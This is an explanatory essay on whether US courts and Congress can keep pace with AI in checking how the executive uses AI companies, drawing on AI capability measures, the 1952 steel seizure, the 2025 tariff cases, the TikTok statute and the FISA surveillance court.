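# Whether courts and legislatures can keep pace with AI and check how the executive uses AI companies

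## The executive's powers over AI companies and the checks on them

The executive is the part of a government that carries out the law. In the United States, it consists of the president and the departments and agencies the president directs, including the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce. These departments often deal with frontier AI companies, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A department may buy a company's models, limit where the company sells them, ask to test them before release, or disagree with the company about how the military may use them.

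Courts and legislatures have the task of keeping such dealings within the law. They usually work over months or years, and AI models change a great deal in that time, so it is an open question whether they can still do it. The answer depends on their institutional capacity, meaning the expertise, information, time and legal powers that a court or legislature has for doing its work. The cases are mostly American because the United States has the fullest public record. (Parliamentary systems differ in a way worth keeping in mind: ministers there usually command a majority in the legislature that oversees them.)

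### Ways to use or direct an AI company

An executive has several means of getting what it wants from an AI company, and some of them look nothing like regulation.

- Contracts and their terms: a department buys access to a model and bargains with the company over which uses the contract permits.
- Exclusion from contracts: a department stops buying, or goes further and makes a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its contracts on security grounds.
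- Export controls: the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends chips, software or technical knowledge abroad, and can refuse to grant one.
- Emergency production powers: under the Defense Production Act of 1950 the president can make a company fill government orders ahead of its other customers' orders.
- Early access to models: government testers get a new model before the public does, generally by agreement with the company.
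- Voluntary agreements: a company promises the government to behave in a certain way, with no statute behind the promise and usually no penalty for breaking it.

Agencies also have the ordinary powers of a regulator. They write binding rules, decide disputes, investigate with subpoenas and audits, and enforce with fines and lawsuits (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024, *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*). The usual rulemaking process is deliberately slow. The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers them, and only then issues the final rule.

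Many of the powers listed above avoid that procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies must act, exempts matters relating to contracts from notice and comment, though procurement law has its own rules. A voluntary agreement needs only signatures. The public may never learn the terms. One power can also strengthen another, since a company waiting for an export licence may think it prudent to volunteer for something else.

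### What courts can and cannot do

Courts check the executive through judicial review, in which they decide whether an official had legal authority for an action, followed the legally required procedure and respected the constitution. When reviewing an agency's decision, a court normally considers only the administrative record, which the agency itself compiles from the documents it had before it when it decided.

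Courts also defer to the executive on some matters, accepting its judgment unless it is unreasonable. For 40 years, under the Supreme Court's 1984 Chevron decision, they deferred to agencies on the meaning of vague statutes. The Court ended that rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Brookings' *As technology races forward, the ability to deal with it races in reverse* (2024) criticises the decision for replacing the judgment of expert agencies with that of non-expert judges. Courts still defer on facts and predictions, though, and above all on national security. Judges therefore have the most freedom on questions of law, and much less on questions such as whether a particular model endangers a military network, where technical knowledge would help most.

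A federal lawsuit usually starts before a single judge in a district court, though some statutes send a challenge straight to a court of appeals. The losing side can appeal to a panel of three appeals judges, then ask for an en banc rehearing (a new hearing by all the active judges of that court), and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. This can take years. In the meantime, a court can issue a preliminary injunction, which halts an action while the lawsuit about it continues, or a stay, which suspends a ruling or a government action for a time. To get a preliminary injunction, the plaintiff (the person or company suing) must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order.

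Stays can help either side. A company can ask a court to stay the government's action. If a court blocks the action with an injunction, the government can ask a higher court to stay the injunction, which would put the action back into force during the appeal. Whichever side wins at this stage often gets its way for months, regardless of the final judgment.

A court cannot start a case itself; someone must sue. As Sharma and Rozenshtein explain, the person suing must have suffered a concrete injury, which is hard to show when the harms of AI are diffuse or indirect. They were writing about lawsuits against companies, but the same rule applies to lawsuits against the federal government. A company that loses its government contracts can easily show an injury because it has lost revenue. A company that gave in to pressure and kept its contract also has an injury, but may not want to disclose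 it. Members of the public who object to how the government uses the company's model may have no case until they can show how that use harmed them.

A case can also become moot while it is pending, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything. Courts usually decline to decide moot cases, so an executive may avoid a ruling on whether a measure was legal by withdrawing it before judgment.

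### What legislatures can and cannot do

Congress can check the executive without waiting for an injured party to sue. Its committees can investigate any executive dealing with an AI company, hold hearings, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The Senate confirms or rejects the president's nominees for senior posts, which gives senators a chance to get answers and commitments from them. Congress also controls spending, so it can forbid a department to spend money on a certain use of AI or require a report before it releases the money. It can also pass statutes, and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is a regular opportunity to write rules for military AI, because Congress passes this defence policy law every year while many other bills fail.

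Members of Congress can get help with the substance from their own staff and from nonpartisan congressional support agencies. These include the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes analyses for members and committees.

The main limit on Congress is that it cannot enforce the law itself. The executive does that, even when the executive is the suspect. If a witness defies a congressional subpoena, prosecution normally depends on the Justice Department, which is part of the executive. A single chamber of Congress also cannot cancel a decision it dislikes, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had allowed this, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). To overrule a president, both chambers must pass a new statute and, if the president vetoes it, override the veto by a two-thirds vote in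 each. A hearing is much easier to arrange, but its effect depends on whether the official testifying has anything to fear from the committee.

### Expertise, information and speed

Scholars of law and technology call the general worry that law cannot keep up with technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, and others argue that technologies develop faster and faster while legislation stalls, regulations become hard to change and lawsuits move slowly. As a result, they say, old rules continue to govern things they no longer fit, and new things escape oversight altogether. Most of this literature concerns the law that governs companies and their inventions. Checking the government's own conduct is a different problem because the government also holds much of the evidence and can often act without waiting for anyone.

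"Keeping pace" also mixes up three needs that call for different remedies. Courts and legislatures need expertise, meaning people who understand AI models well enough to judge a claim about them. They need information about the particular dispute, such as the terms of a contract, the results of a test or the real reason for a decision. They also need speed, so that they can act before events have settled the outcome. Excellent technical advisers can't tell a court what is in a contract that neither party discloses, and a committee that has every document may still hold its hearing a year too late.

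Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan said during the argument of a case about the internet that she and her colleagues "are not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet," according to Brookings. Sharma and Rozenshtein say that agencies have more expertise; the Federal Trade Commission, for instance, employs technologists and data scientists. They add that agencies move faster than Congress and, unlike courts, can drop earlier positions when circumstances change.

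Both pieces count these as advantages for the public because both picture an agency restraining a company. When the agency itself needs restraint, the same advantages show how far its overseers lag behind it. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. Sharma and Rozenshtein also report that many agencies are chronically short of money and lose candidates to better-paying private employers, so much of the expertise is in the AI companies. A company has good reason to share what it knows with a judge if it is suing the government, but not if it is content with its contract.

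Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that AI companies keep much of the important information about training and deployment as trade secrets, and that outsiders without investigative powers depend on whistleblowers, who risk their careers. Classification adds further secrecy to companies' dealings with the military. An agency can subpoena a company's secret information, but that doesn't give Congress or a court access to the agency's own files.

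### How fast AI changes during one lawsuit

Speed is the easiest of the three needs to measure. For example, the 206 days from 3 March to 25 September 2026 cover one of the two lawsuits that Anthropic brought against the US government that year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines AI models' scores on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists the models that set a new record on release. When the stretch began, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex held the record at 156.2. GPT-5.4 Pro took it on 5 March with 158.6, GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April with 161.7, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with 162.5. The list uses data from 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's page on that model gives it a score of 167, which makes four new record holders in 206 days.

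GPT-4, by contrast, came out in March 2023 and led the index for 352 days, according to Epoch AI's history of the index. A lawsuit of the same length that began the day GPT-4 was released would have ended with it still in the lead. The median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks.

The count of leaders is a rough measure, because Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score as a new leader. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, well within the margin of error. In another edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, and the count for the lawsuit drops to three. The index's rate of increase is less sensitive to such small differences. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared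 with 6 points a year for models without this training. At 14 points a year, the top score rises about 8 points in 206 days, which would take about 16 months at the slower rate.

Another common measure is the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. METR originally found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its revised series of January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, reported a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*,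 using METR's horizon for 80% success. Each doubling time can be used to calculate how much the horizon grows over the course of the lawsuit.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 206 days |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from 2019, original series | about 7 months | about 2 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | 4.2 months | about 3 times |
| METR, since 2024, revised series | 89 days | about 5 times |

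The figures vary widely, and there are reasons not to rely on the bottom row. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's earlier suggestion of an acceleration in 2024 rested on six data points, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also says that all the tasks behind its original estimate came from software engineering or research, while AI ability varies greatly across kinds of task. A horizon for software work is therefore only weak evidence of a model's skill at, say, sorting intercepted messages, which a dispute with a defence department may be about. Still, on any of these figures, the models on sale at the end of such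 a lawsuit differ materially from those on sale at its start.

### Two speeds that people confuse

This does not show that the court was too slow. Most of the worry about pace conflates how fast AI capabilities advance with how fast the executive acts, and different legal questions depend on each.

Answers to factual questions about AI become outdated as its capability grows. These questions include whether a supplier could interfere with its model after delivery, whether the model would be dangerous in an adversary's hands, and whether an export rule still covers the systems its drafters had in mind. A court that relies on an administrative record from March may be describing a product that is no longer sold in September. A statute that defines "advanced AI" by a fixed technical threshold runs the same risk over a longer period.

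Other questions do not change as new models come out. A judge in 1990 could have decided in much the same way whether a statute authorised an exclusion, whether the department gave the company notice and a chance to reply, and whether it was punishing the company for what its executives had said in public. But the executive can act so quickly that a court's answer may come too late to be useful. A department can cut off a supplier in a day. If the courts take seven months, the department may by then have moved its work to a competitor and retrained its staff, or withdrawn the measure and left the case moot.

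A company that wins after 206 days recovers the right to compete for contracts, but by then the model it was selling when the dispute began is several releases old, and customers who left in the meantime may not return. Early injunctions, and early stays of them, therefore matter more in a fast-moving market.

One view is that courts and legislatures are now too slow, and know too little about AI, to check how the executive uses AI companies. The other is that they are adequate once someone alerts them, because a judge can quickly halt an unlawful measure under old, general rules of law. Anthropic's two lawsuits of 2026, one in California and one in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, directly test the second view.

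## How fast courts and Congress moved on steel, tariffs and TikTok

American judges had ruled quickly on major government measures before Anthropic sued. They did so after President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 and after President Donald Trump imposed tariffs under an emergency statute in 2025. In January 2025 they decided whether Congress could force the sale of the video app TikTok two days before the deadline. None of these disputes concerned an AI company, but their dates show how fast the ordinary process moves when everyone involved knows time is short.

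The counts below start from the executive's action or, for TikTok, from the statute's enactment. "First ruling" means the first court decision on whether the measure was lawful.

| Measure | Starting date | Days to first ruling | Days to Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 22 | 55 |
| Tariffs citing illegal drugs | 1 February 2025 | 116 | 384 |
| Worldwide tariffs | 2 April 2025 | 56 | 324 |
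| TikTok statute | 24 April 2024 | 226 | 268 |

Even the steel case took slightly longer than the median time a leader has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, which is about seven weeks.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In the winter of 1951–52, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract, and the union eventually called a national strike for 9 April. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers under Sawyer's orders. The companies sued at once.

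A district judge refused the steel companies an emergency order on 9 April. On 30 April another judge found the seizure unlawful and issued a preliminary injunction. The court of appeals stayed the injunction the same day, so the government kept the mills. On 3 May the Supreme Court agreed to take the case without waiting for the court of appeals. It heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June, by six votes to three, that Truman had no power to seize the mills. He gave them back that day.

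In the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black found that no statute or clause of the Constitution authorised the seizure. Two statutes let the government take property under certain conditions, but its lawyers admitted that it had not met them. They called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the emergency. Black also noted that in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

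Lawyers now cite the case mostly for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories.

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because it includes his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate to him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president must rely on his own powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority, and the outcome depends a good deal on circumstances.
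3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its weakest, and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power over the matter that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set other procedures in three statutes and Truman had followed none of them.

Sorting an action in this way mostly requires reading statutes, which largely explains why the steel case took only 55 days. Truman had issued his order publicly, so nobody had to uncover what he had done. The companies owned the mills, had an obvious injury, and could afford the best lawyers in the country, including John W. Davis, the Democratic candidate for president in 1924. The government's officials swore that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea, but the Court could assume this was true and still rule against Truman,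 because the size of the emergency did not settle whether he had the power. The judges also didn't need to know how steel was made. An AI company that disputes a department's statutory authority to exclude it is asking for the same kind of ruling.

Congress took no action in the eight weeks between the steel seizure and the ruling, although Truman reported the seizure to it on 9 April and wrote again on 21 April.

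The government ran the companies' property for the whole 55 days, even though a judge had ruled against it on day 22. But the Supreme Court limited the harm to the companies. When it took the case, it left the stay in place and barred Sawyer from changing wages or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. The companies most feared a wage rise, because they could hardly have taken it back from their workers after winning. After the ruling, the strike that Truman had tried to prevent went ahead and lasted more than seven weeks.

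### The emergency tariffs of 2025

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allows a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat to "regulate" imports, among other things. No president had used it to impose tariffs before 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). On 1 February 2025, Trump announced IEEPA tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. On 2 April he announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner, citing the trade deficit.

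Trump could change the tariff rates by signing another order. Less than a week after imposing the worldwide tariffs, he raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%, as Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the federal Court of International Trade, which ruled on 28 May, without a trial, that the tariffs were unlawful. The next day a district judge in Washington reached the same conclusion in a case brought by two other small businesses.

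Neither ruling stopped the tariffs, because the courts put both on hold. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, paused the first ruling the day after it came out. On 29 August, all the Federal Circuit's active judges heard the case together and held, with four dissenting, that the tariffs were unlawful, but the court left them in force so that the government could go to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court took both cases in September, heard argument on 5 November, and held by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. By then, the government had kept collecting the tariffs for 268 days after the first ruling against them.

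It is hard to see why the tariff case took about six times as long as the steel case. Trump's orders were public, the plaintiffs had money at stake, and the dispute depended on the meaning of two words in a statute, "regulate" and "importation". The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. As Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in his dissent, it claimed only Jackson's first category, so if the statute did not authorise the tariffs, the government had no other legal basis for them.

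Procedure explains most of the difference in speed between the steel and tariff cases. In 1952 the Supreme Court took the steel case before the court of appeals had ruled and decided it 20 days after argument. In 2025 it waited for the full Federal Circuit to rule on the tariffs, then took 107 days from argument to decision. Seven justices wrote opinions in each case, so the number of opinions doesn't explain the longer wait. A plausible explanation is that the harm from tariffs seemed less urgent, since the government can refund them.

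The plaintiffs also had to guess which court to use. The trade court held that only it could hear such cases, while the district judge held that he could hear them too. The Supreme Court sided with the trade court on this point and ordered the district court case dismissed, even though it agreed with the district judge about the tariffs.

Congress, which holds the power to tax imports, did not end the tariffs in those 384 days, though members introduced bills that would have required its approval for new ones. In his dissent, Kavanaugh objected to what he took to be Roberts's suggestion that only a two-thirds vote in both chambers could overcome the president. He argued that Congress was not a "helpless bystander", because the executive needs money every year to carry out its tariffs and either chamber can refuse to provide it. He is right that Congress has this power, but as he also says,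 it usually packages many spending items together, so a chamber that withheld this money would have had to put other spending at risk.

### What happened to the money

The Supreme Court did not decide what should happen to the money the government had already collected. More than 330,000 importers had paid about $166 billion. That averages roughly $430 million a day over the 384 days, so each extra month of litigation added about $13 billion to the amount in dispute. Kavanaugh predicted that refunding it would be a "mess", a word he took from the oral argument.

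On 4 March 2026 Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered the customs agency to give refunds to all importers, including those that had never sued. The government's lawyers argued that importers had to file a claim in his court, and that over 2,000 companies had done so for that reason, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Of International Trade Orders Nationwide Tariff Refunds* (2026). But FBT Gibbons' *To File Or Not To File* (2026) found that the trade court had put nearly all of these cases on hold.

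Eaton suspended his order after two days because the customs agency said its systems could not process so many entries without extensive manual work. The National Law Review's *IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026) compares the problem with an earlier mass refund of an unlawful tax on harbour use. The customs service took four years to publish a procedure for that refund and eventually paid out about $730 million. The tariff refunds were more than 200 times as large.

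The agency did much better this time. It set up an online system and by August had repaid more than $115 billion, over two-thirds of the total (Rogelberg, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026). Most of those still waiting were small companies. Some had run into technical errors or sent in the wrong paperwork, and others had imported through a larger company whose name was on the customs forms.

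Eaton had returned to a universal refund order in April, and by August the government was arguing that he had exceeded his authority, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). The argument rests on *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court sharply limited federal courts' power to issue injunctions protecting people who are not parties to a lawsuit. Eaton had concluded that the decision does not bind the trade court. On 8 October he certified a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, and in November the importers' lawyers asked him to order automatic refunds for the whole class. The government has until 9 December to respond. Importers that had not sued were still in court over whether they would benefit nearly nine months after the government lost in the Supreme Court.

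Even a full refund would go only to whoever paid the customs bill. Importers had passed some of the cost on to their customers, who have no claim on the government.

The ruling did not end tariffs either. Trump replaced some of them under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments deficits. The Congressional Research Service notes that government lawyers had told the Federal Circuit in the earlier case that Section 122 had no obvious application to trade deficits. The 150-day limit is less than half the time the courts had needed to decide on the worldwide tariffs. If the executive loses in court and switches to another statute, the legal challenge has to start over, and a short-lived measure may expire before the courts reach a final ruling.

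### The TikTok statute

TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a company with operations in China, and American officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or influence what they saw. Trump acted first, using IEEPA in August 2020 to prohibit certain dealings with ByteDance, and the Commerce Department listed the prohibited transactions in September. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect, finding that IEEPA did not authorise them. Of the rulings in these disputes, these come closest to what a company would want, because TikTok kept its business and had nothing to recover later.

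Trump had also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The order led to a lawsuit, which was paused, and then to two years of failed negotiations with the Biden administration. The House passed a bill by 352 votes to 65 in March 2024, the Senate agreed by 79 to 18 in April, and President Joe Biden signed it on 24 April. Congress can evidently move quickly in the final stages, but the law came more than three and a half years after the first executive order.

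The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act made it unlawful for American companies to distribute or host TikTok from 19 January 2025, 270 days after enactment, unless ByteDance sold it first. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Congress also required challengers to go straight to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, which avoided the confusion over which court should hear the later tariff cases. Reformers have since proposed using both the deadline and the direct route to an appeals court in other disputes.

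TikTok, ByteDance and some users sued in May 2024, and the appeals court upheld the statute on 6 December, leaving the Supreme Court six weeks to rule. The challengers applied to the Court on 16 December, and two days later it agreed to hear the case in full. Briefing ended on 3 January 2025, and the Court heard argument on 10 January. On 17 January it unanimously upheld the statute, rejecting the claim that it violated the freedom of speech.

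In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court kept its ruling narrow, writing that the new technology called for caution and that the short time it had to consider the case called for even more. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, complained that he had had only "a fortnight" and called his own observations tentative.

TikTok was also the only one of the three disputes that involved much technology. The government said that ByteDance used American data to train the recommendation algorithm, that engineers in China maintained it, and that monitoring the flow of data would be difficult. TikTok proposed safeguards short of a sale. The Court gave "substantial respect" to the government's informed judgment on national security and asked whether there was good evidence for it, rather than working out for itself whether the safeguards would be effective. The government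 also submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the Court decided the case without relying on it.

More time might not have changed the result. Earlier decisions required the Supreme Court to defer to Congress's predictions, and the appeals court, which had the case for about seven months, upheld the statute even when it assumed a stricter test applied. But the Supreme Court could rule so quickly only because the justices didn't have to resolve the technical questions themselves.

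### A law that nobody enforced

TikTok shut itself down on the eve of the deadline and came back within hours. Biden had already said he would not enforce the deadline, which fell on his last full day in office (Fitzhenry, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*, 2025). On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the statute for 75 days. Congress had provided for an extension if the president certified progress towards a sale, but Trump's order did not use that provision. He renewed the order repeatedly during 2025.

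The first order did not reassure Apple and Google enough to restore TikTok to their app stores. They risked penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they supplied with the app, which had over 170 million American users. They restored it on 13 February, after the Justice Department gave them assurances, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* (2025).

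Further letters followed on 5 April. In those collected in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others that they had not violated the statute and had incurred no liability. In the letters to Apple and Google, she also "irrevocably" gave up any claims the United States might have had against them for the period in question. A later administration that wanted to enforce the law for those months would have to overcome that promise. The department did not make the letters public until July, when it released them in response to a freedom of information request (Rozenshtein, *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement*, 2025).

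Bondi argued that shutting TikTok down abruptly would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the statute, properly read, did not infringe on those duties. Refusing to carry out a statute looks like a clear example of Jackson's third category, in which a president acts against the will of Congress. Bondi avoided that category by reading the statute so that it did not conflict with the president's wishes. Her argument seems weak, since Congress had set an exact date and allowed only one extension, but no court ruled on it.

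A court was unlikely to review the decision not to enforce the TikTok statute. Congress had given only the Attorney General the power to enforce it, and Bondi wrote that her department would intervene in lawsuits to protect that exclusive authority. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts presume that they cannot review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. The companies that the statute restricted had no reason to sue because they had what they wanted.

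In September 2025 Trump approved a deal, and on 22 January 2026, 368 days after the deadline, a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20% took over TikTok's American operations. Congress had already decided how much delay to allow for a sale, though a defender of the longer delay can say that it produced one without cutting off 170 million people, which may well be the better outcome for them. The statute also left it to the president to determine whether a sale met its requirements, so the same official could postpone the duty to sell and declare that the parties had fulfilled it.

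This arrangement could be useful to an executive that uses AI companies. Suppose Congress forbade a department to use AI models for a certain kind of surveillance, and a company supplied them anyway. The Attorney General could promise the company it would face no liability. The company would have no reason to complain, and the people under surveillance might not know about it.

### Interim harm, and what speed failed to secure

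The executive lost the steel and tariff disputes in the Supreme Court, but its early losses did it little harm because courts stayed the first rulings, which kept its measures in force until the Supreme Court decided. How the plaintiffs fared depended on what kind of harm they suffered in the meantime and whether anyone could undo it.

Importers can recover unlawful tariffs relatively easily, because customs law provides for refunds and they can prove exactly what they paid. An AI company that a department unlawfully excluded from contracts would probably never recover its lost sales. The federal government is generally immune from claims for damages unless Congress has consented to them, and the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually challenge an agency's decision, does not allow a court to award money for losses the decision caused. In 1952, the steel companies similarly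 argued that they might not be able to recover compensation for an unlawful seizure, and Justice Black accepted this as a reason to decide the case quickly.

The terms of a stay matter nearly as much as the length of the lawsuit. In the 1952 steel case, the Supreme Court's condition on wages protected the companies from the change that would have been hardest to reverse. The courts attached no condition as effective to the tariff stays, and importers that could not afford higher costs for a year had to raise prices or cut back.

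The courts could move quickly in the steel case only because the order was public, the plaintiffs were ready to sue within hours, and the Supreme Court was willing to bypass the court of appeals. Even so, the owners did not get their mills back until the 55th day. The first court in the tariff case also moved quickly, ruling 44 days after the businesses sued, but stays kept importers from benefiting for another 268 days. The final ruling neither secured prompt refunds for importers that had not sued nor ended tariffs under other statutes.

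The courts could move quickly on TikTok only because Congress set a deadline and named a court, and because judges accepted much of the government's account of how the app worked. The courts met the deadline with two days to spare, but Congress could not ensure by setting a deadline that the executive would enforce the law once that date passed.

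## How the US surveillance court came to need technical advisers

The disputes over steel, tariffs and TikTok reached court quickly because anyone could read the order or statute involved. The surveillance programmes that the US government ran with telephone and internet companies after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were secret. A special court supervised the largest of them from the mid-2000s, and its judges could refuse requests or attach conditions. But most of their information about the technology came from the government, and some of it was wrong for years.

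### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, after investigations found that intelligence agencies had spied on American activists and politicians. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the federal district courts, and they serve for up to seven years alongside their ordinary work. Most of their rulings stay classified unless the government releases them.

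In a traditional FISA application, the government names a target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge hears only the government. Judges also hear only one side when they approve police search warrants, but people usually find out that the police have searched their house, and they can contest the warrant if prosecutors use the evidence. Most people under FISA surveillance never learn of it.

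This worked fairly well while judges were deciding whether a particular person was a spy. After 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without the court's approval, and between 2004 and 2007 his administration brought the programmes under the court's supervision one at a time. The judges then had to rule on whole systems of collection.

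Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, made this a permanent part of their work. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification with rules for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans and searching the data. The court approves it for up to a year or orders the government to fix it. A judge can't tell whether the rules are lawful without knowing what the NSA's machines do with the data.

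The court rarely refuses an application outright. In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 352 applications, not including Section 702 certifications. The judges modified about a fifth of them, denied 15 in part and denied none in full. These figures are weak evidence for critics' claim that the court is a rubber stamp, because they leave out changes the government made to its own applications after the judges raised concerns. They also can't show whether the judges understood what they were approving.

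### The telephone records, 2006 to 2009

In May 2006 the court first allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what anyone said. The court allowed the NSA to search the records only with a number that the agency reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism.

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had also been automatically comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of phone numbers. Of the 17,835 numbers then on the list, only 1,935 had met the court's standard. The NSA had reported to the court that all of them did.

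Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the court's approval had rested on "a flawed depiction" of how the NSA used the records, and that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The error had lasted about two years and eight months, from the start of the court's supervision. The NSA said its staff had thought the condition applied only to archived records, which Walton found hard to believe. It also admitted that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system, so even a judge who asked excellent questions might have struggled to find someone who could answer them.

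Once Walton knew, he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. The requirement lasted about six months.

The programme also had a more basic legal problem, which could be seen without technical knowledge. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, after hearing both sides, held that the statute the government relied on did not authorise bulk collection. The ruling came nine years after the surveillance court first approved the programme, and less than two years after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in June 2013.

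### The internet collection, 2008 to 2011

Under Section 702, the NSA got some messages from the companies that ran people's accounts. It collected others directly from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, with the help of telecommunications companies. The court understood that the equipment on the cables picked out individual messages to, from or about a target.

In May 2011 the government disclosed that the equipment actually picked up "transactions", which could include many messages. For instance, when someone opened a webmail inbox, a single transaction might contain the whole list of emails on the screen. If one of them mentioned a target, the NSA could acquire them all, including messages between Americans inside the United States.

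Judge John Bates asked how often this happened, and the NSA reviewed a sample of about 50,000 transactions by hand. From the results, he estimated that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. In October 2011 he ruled that its rules for handling them violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The NSA tightened the rules, and he approved them in November. The court had first approved this collection in September 2008, so this error also lasted about two years and eight months. Bates noted that it was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. (The other one he had in mind, besides the telephone records, concerned bulk data about internet messages.)

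The court depended on the government to notice and report its own errors. The government did so both times, and the judges ruled within five months of each disclosure, so a defender of the court could say that the system worked. A technical adviser might well have asked in 2008 what exactly the equipment collected, but without access to the equipment, the adviser would have had to trust the NSA's answer, as the judges did. If a department misdescribed an AI model to a court for as long, about 20 models could take the lead in Epoch AI's index before anyone corrected the record, because the leading model has recently kept its place for a median of seven weeks.

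### Yahoo, AT&T and the immunity of 2008

The companies knew more than the judges about what the government was taking from their networks, and the law allowed them to object. In 2007, Yahoo refused to comply with orders under a temporary predecessor of Section 702. The surveillance court ruled against it in April 2008, and a special court of review agreed in August. An appeal by a company was unusual. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government is often the only party before the surveillance court, so the review court mostly hears the government's own appeals.

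Yahoo faced a threatened fine of $250,000 a day and began complying before its appeal ended. Its lawyers could not see the classified procedures they were challenging. The review court published its opinion in January 2009 without naming Yahoo, and the public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved.

The review court also relied on the government's assurance that it kept no database of information collected incidentally about Americans. That is hard to reconcile with later practice under Section 702. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, says the FBI, NSA and CIA routinely search the collected data specifically to find Americans' calls and messages. Although the case had an opposing party, the judges heard only the government's account of what happened to the data.

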